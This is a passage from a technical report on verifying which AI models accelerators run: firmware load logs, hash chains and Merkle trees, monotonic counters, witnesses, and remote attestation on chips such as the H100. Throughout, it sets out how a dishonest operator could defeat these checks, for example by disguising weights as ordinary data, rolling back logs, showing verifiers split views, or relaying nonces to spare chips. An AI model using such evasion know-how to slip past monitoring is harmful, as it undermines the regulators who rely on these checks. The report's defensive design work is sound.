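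### Which bytes are weights?

Every on-chip method depends on the firmware hashing the right part of memory, and nobody has found a way to ensure that it does. Besides the weights, device memory holds programs, intermediate results and a cache of the text the model is working on, and nothing in the bytes marks which ones are weights. Hashing the whole memory would not help, because the working data keeps changing.

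Shavit proposes that the firmware log the memory regions that supposedly hold the weights, along with a copy of the compiled program running on the chip. The verifier could later match that program to the prover's source code and work out where the code puts its weights. Changes to how standard tools such as PyTorch allocate memory might make this easier. If the prover doesn't want to reveal its source code, the comparison would need a confidential procedure. In a more invasive option that Shavit describes, a server trusted by the verifier would check and sign each program before the firmware would run it, much as iPhones run only signed apps. The prover would then need approval for every change to its code on the chip, which would be a heavy burden for a company that updates its software daily.

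Baker and colleagues set out a fuller procedure. It assumes that the accelerators and host processors all have secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving traces. When the operator loads a job, it declares in a fixed format whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. The code needs no separate declaration because the operator has to load it anyway.

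The system software (the firmware and operating system) then checks the declaration against the job's code and the data it handles. It can check that the code is structured as expected and that data moves as expected. During training, for example, the chips regularly pool their results in operations that involve the weights, and the finished weights are the main data to leave the cluster at the end.

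Baker and colleagues offer three ways to carry out these checks:

- The system software runs them itself.
- The verifier runs them under confidential computing, which lets it keep some details of the tests from the prover.
- The system software signs a log of the relevant data, and the verifier tests it later.

With a signed log, the verifier can re-examine old evidence when its methods improve. Baker and colleagues suggest that this could deter long violations, even if the prover knows that today's tests are unreliable.

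Checking a declaration when the prover is trying to mislead the verifier is still an open problem, one of the main ones Baker and colleagues list for verification on the chip. A prover could declare the weights of an approved model, and really have them in memory, while the job computes with other weights disguised as ordinary data. The record would then have a correct digest and a valid signature but describe the wrong model.

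One check is to rerun a random sample of the server's past requests on a trusted cluster with the declared weights. If the outputs differ, the server may have used other weights. This requires stored requests and computation reproducible enough to compare, which Baker and colleagues think is achievable with little overhead for inference. They also consider code that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Comparing intermediate results as well as final answers would make such a switch harder to hide, though they warn that such defences are heuristic and that new attacks may get past them.

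The verifier can also ask what the rest of the memory is for. The H100 that Chantasantitam and colleagues used has 94 GB, so a declared shard of 17.5 GB leaves 76.5 GB, enough for four more shards of the same size. Honest operators need much of that space for the cache, so the remaining space is not evidence of cheating. But limiting undeclared memory to suit the declared job would reduce what a prover could hide there.

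Honest operators may also have good reasons to make weights hard to find. *CloakLM* describes how to obscure the layout of GPU memory to protect models from theft. A log could work alongside this protection if the operator gave the firmware, but not the rest of the system, the information needed to reorder the weights.

### Changes after the measurement

A correct hash does not prove what the chip is running five minutes later, because by then the operator could have overwritten some layers, attached an adapter or replaced the whole model. Attestation at launch has the same weakness.

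The most direct remedy is for the firmware to make the hashed region read-only. If the operator wanted to write to it, the firmware would end the old load record, allow the change and then hash the region again. The firmware would have to control the permissions, rather than the operator's driver software.

Another approach is to keep checking. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, built such a system for edge devices whose manufacturer wants only its authorised model to run. After every few dozen to few hundred tokens (pieces of text) that the model produces, a protected part of the device selects some layers at random and tests them for a hidden watermark. If a model has *L* layers, somebody has altered *a* of them, and each round tests *k*, then the chance that *r* rounds all miss the change is

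(C(*L* − *a*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*))^*r*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With 32 layers, two of them altered and four tested each time, a single round misses the change 76% of the time, but ten rounds all miss it only 6.6% of the time.

Between these tests, the system watches the memory pages that belong to the model and blocks execution if anything modifies them. This covers replaced parts and added adapters. But Zhang and colleagues trust the operating system to report which pages hold the weights. In a data centre the prover runs the operating system, so the firmware would have to do this instead, and it would again need to know where the weights are.

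A load log could support similar spot checks, using the Merkle tree instead of a watermark. The shard in the example has about 2.1 million blocks. If the prover had altered 1% of them, rehashing 460 random blocks would expose the change with 99% probability while reading less than 4 MB. If the prover had replaced the entire model, rehashing almost any single block would reveal it. Spot checks would nearly always miss a change to one block, and catching it would require rehashing the whole shard, which takes 0.2 seconds. None of these checks would find a second model in a part of memory that the operator never declared.

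The code can also change after the check. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of an attacker who makes a robot run a genuine program for the wrong task, so that the robot reports no obstacle where there is one. Their system traces what the CPU and GPU execute and compares each GPU program with a list of those allowed at that point. They tested it on a small NVIDIA board for robots and other embedded devices, and it trusts the operating system and drivers. The test shows that a system can monitor a GPU while it runs, but not yet on a machine whose owner is the suspect.

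### Training runs and other work

Training changes the weights at every step, so the digest from the start of a run is soon out of date. Recording each new version would fill the log with digests that match nothing in the registry. Random snapshots work better for training. The prover keeps a record of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. The verifier can then repeat part of the run on a trusted cluster and check whether this produces the weights in the snapshot. Because training rarely repeats exactly, the comparison has to allow for small differences.

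The main risk for a log of deployed models is that a company could declare a training run to hide that its staff are using the model. A simple test is to compare the digests of two snapshots taken hours apart. If they match, the chip was not updating those weights. The company could defeat this test by making trivial changes to the weights, but it would then have to produce a training record that explained those changes.

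Some training methods also have the model generate text or attempt tasks and then learn from the results. The chips run the model during this kind of training, so an agreement would have to specify when that counts as use.

The same accelerators also run jobs that involve no AI model, such as climate simulations. Shavit sees no simple way to tell a chip that is training a neural network from one doing exempt work. Baker and colleagues list several options. The prover could move such work to ordinary processors or do the same task with a neural network, which the verifier could check in the usual way. For a physics simulation, the verifier could rerun a stretch between two saved states. The verifier could also try to classify the job from its code or its pattern of data movement, or inspect the job directly if nothing in it is secret.

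Shavit concludes that some chips will have to be exempt from logging until one of these methods is reliable, and that the verifier can press the prover to start logging more of them over time. The exemptions matter most when the prover claims that a suspended model never ran, because the prover would also have to account for every exempt chip with enough memory to hold part of the model.

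## Keeping the log append-only and complete

A correct load record is of little use if the prover can delete it later. The log must therefore be append-only, meaning that nobody can change or remove an old entry unnoticed, and complete up to the present. Append-only logs rest on well-tested cryptography. Completeness is harder because someone or something the prover can't tamper with has to track how long the log should be.

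### Chaining the entries together

The simplest append-only log is a hash chain. Whenever the chip makes a new entry *e*ₙ, it hashes the entry together with the previous chain value:

*c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ)

The chain starts from an agreed value, *c*₀, such as 32 zero bytes. The latest chain value depends on every entry so far and on their order.

Suppose a chip has recorded four loads, and the third was a model that the regulator had suspended. The chip has computed

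*c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀ ‖ *e*₁)
*c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁ ‖ *e*₂)
*c*₃ = *H*(*c*₂ ‖ *e*₃)
*c*₄ = *H*(*c*₃ ‖ *e*₄)

and signed *c*₄. The prover deletes *e*₃ and hands over the other three entries. The verifier recomputes *c*₁ and *c*₂, then hashes *c*₂ with *e*₄. The result doesn't match *c*₄, because the chip used *c*₃ at that step, and the prover can't find a substitute for *e*₃ that would repair the chain.

The prover could instead build a new chain from the three remaining entries, but it would have no signature for the final value. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for robots, warns that an attacker who replaces an entire log and every outside checkpoint can produce a new chain with no internal errors. To detect this, the verifier needs a signature, a timestamp or an earlier chain value that the attacker does not control.

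Since every load record has a signed entry number, the gap between the second and fourth entries would also reveal the deletion. The chain helps if the prover later extracts the chip's private key. The prover could then sign a harmless third entry with the right number, but a verifier who already held *c*₄ would see that the new entry was inconsistent with it.

Many servers already compute hash chains in their trusted platform modules (TPMs). A TPM has registers that software can change only by "extending" them, which replaces a register's value with the hash of the old value and a new measurement. TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the standard for these chips, explains that this lets a TPM accumulate any number of measurements in a small amount of memory. The host keeps the full list of measurements in an ordinary file, and a verifier checks the file against the register.

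An accelerator could work the same way, with a 32-byte chain value on the chip and the records on the host's disk. The measurements would have to include the model, and *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out that not all current deployments do this. TPM registers are also volatile and start over after a reset. A load log has to continue across restarts, or the prover could present the records from some sessions and omit others.

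### One log for 100,000 chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators that each make 20 records a day, at 300 bytes per record. Twenty records would cover the start and end of six loads, plus a routine entry every three hours to show that the chip is still running.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records per day | 100,000 × 20 | 2 million |
| Data per day | 2 million × 300 bytes | 600 MB |
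| Records per second, on average | 2 million ÷ 86,400 | 23 |
| Records per year | 2 million × 365 | 730 million |
| Data per year | 600 MB × 365 | 219 GB |
| One chip's data per year | 20 × 365 × 300 bytes | 2.2 MB |
| Proof that one record is in the year's log | 30 digests × 32 bytes | 960 bytes |

A year's log would fit on an ordinary disk. A chain works well for a single chip, because the verifier can read all 2.2 MB and recompute every value. It works badly for the whole fleet, because to prove that one record belongs to a single chain of 730 million, the prover would have to supply the digests of all the later records, about 12 GB on average.

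Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this problem with a Merkle tree whose leaves are the log entries. A hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that an event was present in a log of 80 million events, while their prototype needed 3 KB. This inclusion proof works like the one for a model's shards, with one digest for each level of the tree. A tree with 30 levels above its leaves has room for about 1.07 billion records, so each proof for the year's log needs 30 digests.

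The tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that a longer log still contains an earlier one unchanged. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* specifies both proofs for the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Suppose the verifier has kept the root *k* of a tree with four entries, and the log has since grown to seven. The log server hashes the three new entries into one digest, *l*, and the new root is *H*(*k* ‖ *l*). The prover sends only *l*, and the verifier checks that *H*(*k* ‖ *l*) equals the new root. If the prover had deleted *e*₃, it could not find an *l* that passed this check.

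The proof is longer when the old tree's size is not a power of two. Proving that a seven-entry log extends a three-entry one takes four digests. Laurie and colleagues show that the number never exceeds log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus one. For the year's log, that is at most 31 digests, or 992 bytes.

The prover can own the server that builds the tree. In Crosby and Wallach's scheme, clients send events to an untrusted logger, and auditors check the logger by demanding proofs. Here the chips would be the clients and the verifier would be an auditor. Their prototype handled 1,750 events a second on a single processor core, far more than the 23 a second this fleet needs.

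The scheme fits AI chips less well in another respect. Clients must pass each new root to the auditors immediately, so that the clients cannot later help the logger change earlier entries. But the prover owns the AI chips and controls the network, so it can hold those messages back.

### Valid logs that mislead

The prover in the four-entry example has better options than deleting *e*₃ from the middle. It can cut the log short by presenting only *e*₁ and *e*₂, with the genuine signature the chip made on *c*₂ when *e*₂ was the latest entry. It can also roll the log back by restoring an old copy of the chip's stored state from just after *e*₂. The chip then records two harmless loads as the new third and fourth entries, with valid signatures.

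If there is more than one verifier, the prover can also show each one a different version of the log. A national regulator might receive the full log while a foreign inspectorate receives the rewritten one, and both versions would pass every check. This attack is known as a split view, and Certificate Transparency is vulnerable to it. Laurie and colleagues say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party, and they leave the remedies to other work.

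To stop the prover from cutting the log short, the verifier can ask the chip directly how long the log is. The verifier sends the chip a random number, or nonce, and the chip signs it together with the latest entry number and chain value. The prover can't reuse an old signature because it won't cover the new nonce.

Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a log that works this way for another purpose. Their system, CORDE, runs an AI agent in a confidential virtual machine and records any user data before the agent sends it outside. A separate protected service numbers each user's records consecutively. When the user asks for the records, the service signs the user's nonce and the latest number, *n*, and the user checks that every record from 1 to *n* is there. To prevent a split view, the log has its own key, and the user checks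 in advance that the agent will write to the log that has that key.

In a benchmark of 723 tasks, all 13,402 requests the agent sent to outside tools matched a record, and recording them lengthened the average task by 0.44%. The software also rejected altered, missing and replayed records in fault tests. But Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator can't copy or roll back the state inside the protected service. A prover who could copy or roll back an accelerator's state would get a fresh signature on an old chain value.

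### Counters that only go up

The usual protection against rollback is a monotonic counter, a hardware number that can only go up. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes how programs use the counters in Intel's SGX, a technology for protecting programs from the rest of the machine. The program raises the counter and saves the new value with its state as a version number. If somebody restores an older state, its version number is lower than the counter, so the program can refuse it.

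According to *CVM-Store* (2026), confidential virtual machines lack such a counter and have to synchronise with a trusted outside party. A load log kept by a host's confidential virtual machine would therefore depend on that party, whereas an accelerator could have its own counter.

Baker and colleagues suggest making the counter from fuses, which the chip can burn but not restore, or from other permanent memory that only allows increases. At 20 records a day, burning one fuse per record would use 36,500 fuses in five years, so a designer might burn one per batch of records instead.

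Batching, however, leaves the latest changes unprotected. *CVM-Store* groups changes into periods called epochs, and an attacker can undo any epoch that the system has not yet committed to the trusted counter. Its stricter mode delays further changes until the current epoch is committed, so a crash loses at most one epoch, while its faster mode can lose two. A chip that burned one fuse a day might let the prover erase a day's loads, including an afternoon's use of a suspended model.

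The firmware needs similar protection. A manufacturer that adds logging to its chips will already have signed earlier firmware without it, and those signatures remain valid. Shavit notes that chips may therefore need anti-rollback protection, usually by storing a minimum version number on the chip, which will not start anything older. The prover could still delay installing the new firmware until just before an inspection. To prevent this, the chip would have to attest at an earlier date that it had been updated.

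### Power cuts

According to *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training models on private data, software with rollback protection must accept only the latest saved state but also recover from crashes. These requirements conflict because a chip can't raise a counter and save a record elsewhere at the same moment. *Chimera* (2026), a design for restoring replicated services after failures, explains what goes wrong with doing either step first.

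If the chip raises the counter to 5 but loses power before saving the fifth record, the verifier will later find a count of 5 and only four records, just as if the prover had deleted one. Excusing such gaps would let the prover hide a model load by cutting the power, but treating them all as cheating would also flag accidental power failures.

If the chip instead saves the record first, the prover can cut the power before the counter goes up, restart the chip and have it save a different fifth record. Both records are valid for the same count, so the prover can later present whichever one it prefers.

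A load log could avoid most of this trouble by keeping the latest chain value next to the counter in the chip's permanent memory, and by delaying the model:

1. The chip writes the new record to the host's disk.
2. It updates the counter and the chain value together.
3. It lets the model run.

If the power fails before step 2, the disk holds an extra record, but the model has not run. If the power fails between steps 2 and 3, the log includes a load that never led to any computation, which does no harm. The prover can't swap in a different record afterwards, because the new record would not match the chain value on the chip.

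The method works only if a power cut never leaves the update in step 2 half finished and the memory survives about 36,500 updates over five years. The prover also has to back up the records on disk, because the verifier would count any missing record against the prover. Nobody has tested the method on an accelerator.

### Witnesses and receipts

A counter no longer helps once the prover can alter the chip. An outside witness that already has the latest root can still detect a rewritten log. The witness needs to store only the root and the log's length. At each exchange, it receives a new root with a consistency proof and accepts the root only if the proof is valid.

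Witnesses can also detect split views by comparing the roots they have received. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass roots to one another or that the logger publish each root where everyone can see it. Publishing a root doesn't disclose the models' digests, although the length of the log shows roughly how many times models were loaded.

Rival states might act as witnesses for each other. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) proposes that services which distrust one another link their logs by recording summaries of each other's. If two states exchanged roots every day, neither could rewrite last month's log without contradicting an entry in the other's.

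A witness can't detect the removal of something it never received. If the exchange takes place at midnight, a prover who can roll back the chip can load a model and erase the record before then. Receipts close this gap because the chip sends each record to a server the verifier trusts, then waits for a signed receipt for the new chain value before running the model. Shavit's snapshot scheme has a similar option.

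CORDE's measurements suggest that receipts would be fast enough. In the benchmark, each record took 43 milliseconds on average, and the log service handled about 880 records a second on three small servers. At that rate, if a power cut forced all 100,000 chips to reload at once, issuing all their receipts would take about two minutes.

The main drawback of receipts is that the chips would depend on a connection to the server. If the connection failed, no chip could start a new model, and whoever ran the server could stop the whole fleet. A data centre with no outside connection would need a sealed server inside the building and an inspector to read it.

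### Four options for completeness

Baker and colleagues list four ways to show that the prover has not hidden any records. They discuss certificates that describe whole computing jobs, but the same methods would apply to load records.

| Option | How it works | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | The chip keeps its records, or a count of them, in permanent memory | Only approved firmware can change that memory, and the count can't overflow | The prover alters or destroys the chip |
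| Continuously powered memory | The chip keeps the records in working memory and stays on | The chip can prove that its power never failed | Any power cut erases the records |
| Compute accounting | Each record states how much computation it covers, and the records must add up to the total | The verifier can check the total separately | A small hidden job fits within the margin of error |
| Offline licensing | The chip limits its own functions unless it receives confirmation that its records arrived | The prover can't forge a confirmation or stop the chip's timer | The prover uses a chip until its licence expires, then discards it |

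Secure storage is the closest to the counter described earlier. The count should include records that the chip has started but not finished, so that the prover can't keep a record out of the count by interrupting it. Storing the records would take 11 MB over five years, which is too much for fuses but a small amount for other kinds of permanent memory.

Keeping the log in continuously powered memory requires no special storage. To show that the power never failed, the firmware can record the time since it last started. Alternatively, the verifier can send the chip an encrypted password at start-up, which the chip keeps only in working memory and returns when asked. Powered memory is unreliable in a large fleet because restarts erase the records. If each of the 100,000 chips restarted once a month, about 3,300 of them would lose their records every day, and the verifier could not tell which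 restarts were deliberate. It would work better if a few machines with backup power held the records for all the others.

Compute accounting can also reveal loads that never produced a record. The other options show that no record has gone missing, but if a prover finds a way to load weights without triggering the firmware, the counter doesn't advance and they miss the load. With compute accounting, the time the chip spent on the hidden job would still be missing from the accounts. The verifier must know how many chips there are and how long they ran, and must be able to rule out overclocking, in which the prover runs a chip faster than its rated speed to fit in extra work. The method suits large violations, since one server used for an afternoon would go unnoticed among the idle hours of a large fleet.

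Offline licensing is a looser form of the receipt. The chip reports at intervals instead of waiting after each record, so it can keep working through a short network failure. However, a week-long licence also gives the prover up to a week of use before anybody notices missing records. If the verifier issues the licences, it can shut down the prover's chips by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could issue its own licences from a small, known set of chips while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would then see every licence but could not refuse one. Sabotaging those few chips could disable the whole fleet, so the prover would want spares in a secure place.

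The options can work together. For example, on-chip storage could cover the time between licences, while compute accounting provides a rough check for loads the firmware missed.

All of them also have a weakness in clusters, because a prover could connect chips that keep logs to altered ones that don't. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check that its neighbours run the required firmware, using certificates that the verifier has signed. Alternatively, the processor that controls the cluster could list every chip's identity in the record, so that a missing or extra chip would be noticeable.

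### How far to trust the time

The entry numbers give the order of the loads but not their dates, which the prover may want to change. A company that used a model internally in July might want the log to show September, after the release. One that used a suspended model might want the load dated before the suspension. A chip's own clock is weak evidence of the date. Software can move even a TPM's clock forward, according to *Package tss*, the documentation of a TPM programming library.

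Outsiders can establish the earliest and latest times a record could have been made without relying on the chip's clock. If the verifier sends the chips a new random value every hour and they add it to their logs, any record that follows the value must have been made after it was sent, because nobody could have predicted it. If a witness received a root at noon, every record under that root existed by noon. With hourly exchanges, the verifier could date each load to within about an hour. Baker and colleagues mention similar constraints for checking when a computation produced its results.

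If the power fails, the chip has no time to write the entry that closes a load, so the end of the load is harder to date. When the chip restarts, it can write an entry that closes all open loads, but they may have ended at any time after its last entry before the power failed. If the chip writes a routine entry every three hours, the uncertainty is at most three hours.

### Broken chips and old records

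A chip that fails completely cannot answer the verifier, and its private key, counter and chain value may all be lost. If 2% of the fleet failed each year, 2,000 chips would be lost, or five or six a day. A prover could also destroy a chip to hide what it had run.

When a chip dies, frequent exchanges with witnesses limit the loss to whatever it had recorded since the last exchange. An agreement could also require the prover to hand over every dead chip for inspection and to explain any failure that came soon after an unusual load. Without such a rule, the prover could easily erase evidence of recent work by destroying a chip.

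A replacement chip can start its own log under a new key. Moving an existing log to new hardware is harder because the log's counter can't move with it. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* transfers the old count as an offset and adds it to the new machine's counter, which starts at zero. This would matter if software on the host kept the log and the operator moved that software between servers.

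A central log service can fail too. CORDE keeps its state on several servers, but if too many crash, it loses its key and can't recover from the stored files alone. The replacement service has a new key, so users who ask for the old records get an error. A load log that must last for years would need copies in several places and an agreed way to recover the key.

The agreement also has to specify how long the prover keeps its records. Ten years of logs from this fleet would take up only 2.2 TB. Model weights would take more storage, and the prover would need to keep them too, because it may have to produce them if a digest is not in the registry. A single copy of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 140 GB, almost two-thirds as much as a year of logs from all 100,000 chips.

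The prover may still want to delete old records, since they show how it uses its chips. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to do this while keeping the log verifiable. Each branch of the tree carries a summary of the entries below it, such as the date of the most recent one, which is hashed into the tree. The logger can then replace an old branch with its digest and prove that everything it deleted was past the agreed age. The summaries could also mark records with unregistered digests, so the prover would have to keep those longer.

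## Proving to a remote verifier that the log is genuine

A prover could generate a consistent log on a laptop, using made-up keys. The verifier therefore needs evidence that a real accelerator, running the agreed firmware, produced the log. Remote attestation can provide this evidence. Accelerators on sale already sign a message attesting to their identity and firmware, and with a load log, they would include the log's latest state in the same message.

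### The roles in an attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines the usual roles. An Attester produces Evidence about itself. A Verifier checks the Evidence against a policy and issues Attestation Results, which a Relying Party uses to decide whether to trust the Attester. For example, a bank's computer might refuse to deal with another system unless the results show that the system is in a good state.

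The Verifier needs endorsements and reference values from outside sources. Endorsements are statements by the chip's maker about the chip and its keys. Reference values are the measurements an unaltered chip should produce, and the maker usually publishes these too.

For a load log, the chip is the Attester, and a regulator or treaty body could be both Verifier and Relying Party. Or it could leave the appraisal to an online service run by the chip's maker. A state checking a rival might not want to depend on a foreign company's verdict, so it would probably run its own appraisal software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* mentions Veraison, an open-source program that does this.

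### One exchange, message by message

Suppose the verifier wants to check the log on chip 3, whose latest entry is number 4,182. The steps below follow the procedure that Gu and colleagues found on NVIDIA's H100, with the log added:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, *N*, which rules out a report saved on a day when the chip was in good order.
2. The chip collects its measurements, *M*, which are hashes of its firmware and settings. It adds its latest entry number and chain value, and signs everything together with its attestation key. The prover's own host and network carry the reply, but any change they made would invalidate the signature.
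3. The verifier obtains the certificates that link the attestation key to the chip's maker, and checks each signature up to the maker's root certificate. This rules out a chip simulated in software and a key that the prover made up. The verifier also asks the maker whether it has revoked any of the certificates, which rules out chips whose keys the maker knows to have leaked.
4. The verifier compares *M* with the reference values for that version of the firmware. A mismatch would expose altered firmware, or an old version without the logging code.
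5. The verifier records the result. If the chip has passed, the verifier reads its log, recomputes the chain and checks that the result matches the signed chain value. This rules out a log with altered or missing entries.

The signed message in step 2 is

*σ* = Sign(*N* ‖ *M* ‖ 4,182 ‖ *c*₄₁₈₂)

A single signature has to cover all four parts. If the chip signed its measurements and its chain value separately, the prover could combine today's firmware measurements with last month's chain value.

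*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* describes a test of a similar message on one workstation with an emulated TPM. One of the TPM's registers held a stand-in for a model's digest. The signed message also covered a nonce and the hash of a record of an AI agent's action. The checking software accepted a normal message, flagged one with a different model digest as "Contested" and a replayed one as "Expired", and rejected a forged record presented with a genuine message. A load log would put the chain value where this test put the hash of the agent's record. Because the TPM was emulated, the test shows that the protocol works but not that a real chip would withstand an attack by its owner.

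### Who supplies the chain value?

In that test, the software requesting the signature also supplied the extra data, and the TPM signed whatever it received. The H100 has a similar limitation. A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how the requesting software provides the nonce and the driver on the host passes the request to the GPU. A prover could therefore make up a log, hash its last chain value together with the verifier's nonce, and submit that hash to the GPU as the nonce, and the GPU would return a genuine signature over it.

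To prevent this, the firmware itself must read the chain value from its protected memory and write it into the report. Outside software must have no way to set that field.

The prover's log server computes the root of the fleet-wide log, and no single chip can confirm it. The verifier can link a chip's entry to that root by asking for proof that chip 3's entry 4,182 is in the tree whose root the outside witnesses hold. The chip's signature shows that the entry is genuine, and the witnesses' copy of the root stops the prover from rewriting the tree later.

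A verifier checking 100,000 chips may not want to send each one its own nonce. The RATS architecture also allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, and "epoch identifiers", which are values that many devices use for a limited period. Timestamps would require the verifier to trust the chips' clocks. The hourly random value that helps to date log entries could also serve as an epoch identifier, and each chip could then produce its report whenever convenient. The verifier would know only that the report was made after that hour's value was sent, so it would also have to set a deadline for receiving it.

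### What accelerators attest to today

Gu and colleagues traced five certificates behind an H100's report:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The key that signed the report belongs to this GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU | The GPU is a genuine NVIDIA product |
| Provisioner | The driver | NVIDIA authorised the issuer of the device's certificate |
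| Model | The driver | The issuer belongs to this type of GPU ("model" here has nothing to do with AI) |
| Root | The driver, but the verifier uses its own copy | The whole chain leads to NVIDIA |

The GPU's fused identity key signs the attestation certificate, and NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate. The checking software replaces the root certificate with its own copy because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a false root and a false chain of certificates beneath it.

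The report contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The checking software downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of permitted hashes for those versions and compares each record with them. If all the records match, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state.

This procedure does not work for a model's weights. NVIDIA cannot publish a permitted hash for every model its customers might load, so a record of the weights would fail the comparison. The check also normally takes place before the GPU is ready for work, so an H100 would produce the same measurements whichever model it later ran.

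A match shows that the chip has firmware NVIDIA approved, but not what the firmware does. Most of it is closed-source, and the developer asked in the forum post what some of the measurements cover. For a load log, the verifier would need to review the logging code and confirm that the hash in the report is the hash of that code. Otherwise it would have to trust the maker's claim that the firmware records every load.

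A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that some Hopper GPUs, the family that includes the H100, fail attestation after a memory repair. The repair permanently turns off faulty memory channels by burning fuses, which changes the measurements, and drivers before version r550.127.05 don't recognise the change as legitimate. In a large fleet, repairs like this would regularly produce suspicious reports, so an agreement would need a way to determine which mismatches are violations.

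The verification result can give more detail than a pass or a fail. In NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, one field gives a certificate's status as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. Another shows whether the answer to the revocation query contains the right nonce. Without this check, a prover could replay an answer from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

### Attested loaders

Software on the host can attest to the weights even though the GPU doesn't attest to them. If a loader in a confidential virtual machine hashes the weights, and the processor signs a measurement of that loader, the verifier can trust the resulting hash as far as it trusts the processor and the loader. Two systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

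*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system for parties who want a model to work on their confidential data without showing it to one another. For example, two banks might want to know whether their lists of suspicious accounts have patterns in common. The system runs on a server that neither party trusts, inside a virtual machine protected by an Intel processor, and uses an H100 in confidential mode.

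At start-up, a script inside the virtual machine hashes the weights and signs

*σ*ₘ = Sign("model" ‖ *H*(weights) ‖ *N*)

The label at the start (simplified here) stops anyone from passing off a signed hash of something else, such as a user's input, as a model measurement. Later statements about the model's answers include *σ*ₘ, so changing the model would invalidate them too.

Getting a hardware signature from the processor for every statement would be slow, so the virtual machine creates its own signing key in memory. The processor attests to that key once, and the virtual machine uses it to sign later statements. In the test of a model answering questions about a private document, hardware signatures added 0.07–0.13% to the running time, compared with 0.003–0.005% for signatures with the in-memory key. The system can also combine statements for several users in a Merkle tree and sign only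 the root.

To check a statement, a user or regulator first verifies the processor's and GPU's certificates, using Intel's and NVIDIA's services, then checks the nonce and compares the model's digest with the expected one. Users have to trust Intel, NVIDIA and the code inside the virtual machine, but not the server's operator or each other. The design does not address side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from indirect signals such as timing.

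Users of CORDE, the system for recording what AI agents disclose, need evidence that the service runs the promised software. Shiina and colleagues deployed it on Microsoft Azure with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on an H100 attached to an AMD processor. The service's software image contains the expected digests of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and the processor's signed evidence covers that image. The service downloads the model's files separately, and a loader checks them against the digests before vLLM, the program that runs the model, can load them. Another start-up check confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and has passed attestation.

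A CORDE user checks only the evidence about the service's software and relies on that software to check the GPU. The user must also trust AMD, NVIDIA, the login system and whoever reviewed the code, since a matching hash gives little assurance if nobody has examined the program it identifies. Shiina and colleagues assume the provider wants to see private data but will not do anything users could detect, much like Shavit's covert adversary.

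The service and the log also check each other. The log service releases the keys to stored conversations only to software with the expected measurement. A fleet's log server would need to check the chips in a similar way, or anyone could add false records to the log.

| | *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* | CORDE | A load log kept by the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware makers | Intel and NVIDIA | AMD and NVIDIA | The accelerator's maker |
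| What hashes the weights | A script in the virtual machine | A loader in the virtual machine | The chip's firmware |
| Where the digest appears | In a signed statement | Inside the software image | In each load record |
| Who checks the GPU | The user or an outside verifier | The service's own software | The verifier |

A signed digest is more useful for a load log than a digest inside a software image, because the verifier can look it up directly in the model registry. With CORDE's method, the verifier would need the image, or a trustworthy description of it, to identify the model from a measurement. The measurement would also change with every software update, even if the model stayed the same.

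Both systems can prove which weights one virtual machine accepted, but not what the GPU ran before that machine started or after it stopped. A company could serve its declared model this way during the day and run another model on the same GPUs at night, outside the protected software. Evidence from these systems would be a useful cross-check on a chip's own log but could not replace it.

### Binding the devices together

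Suppose the prover has altered one of the eight accelerators in a server so that it no longer records anything. When the verifier sends that chip a nonce, the prover forwards it to an unaltered spare in another building, which returns a genuine report with a clean log. The certificate identifies the spare, but the verifier can detect the substitution only if it knows which chip should be in the server. A report that isn't tied to a particular machine proves only that a genuine chip somewhere has that log.

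Evidence from the server's processor has the same weakness. It can show that approved software ran on a genuine processor without showing which GPU that software used.

An encrypted connection can tie the processor's evidence to a particular GPU. When an H100 starts in confidential mode, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and use it to derive the keys for their later communication. If the driver accepts only a GPU that has passed attestation, no other GPU can decrypt the weights it sends. The processor's evidence covers the software in the virtual machine, including the driver, so the verifier can follow the evidence from the processor to the driver and from the driver to that GPU.

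Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, extend this to the AI program itself. They were concerned that an administrator with broad rights over a cluster could enter a protected virtual machine and read its data. Their system works as follows:

1. The user attests a central service, which itself runs in protected hardware, and gives it a policy listing the permitted software.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the processor measures its firmware, which in turn measures the operating system and a special attestation module.
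3. The module asks the GPU driver to attest the GPU, and the virtual machine sends both the processor's and the GPU's reports to the central service.
4. If both reports satisfy the policy, the service gives the module a signing key and registers the machine as attested. This also ensures that only one copy of the virtual machine can act under that identity.
5. The module hashes the running AI program and signs the result. If the hash is on the permitted list, the service releases the program's secrets, such as the keys to its data.

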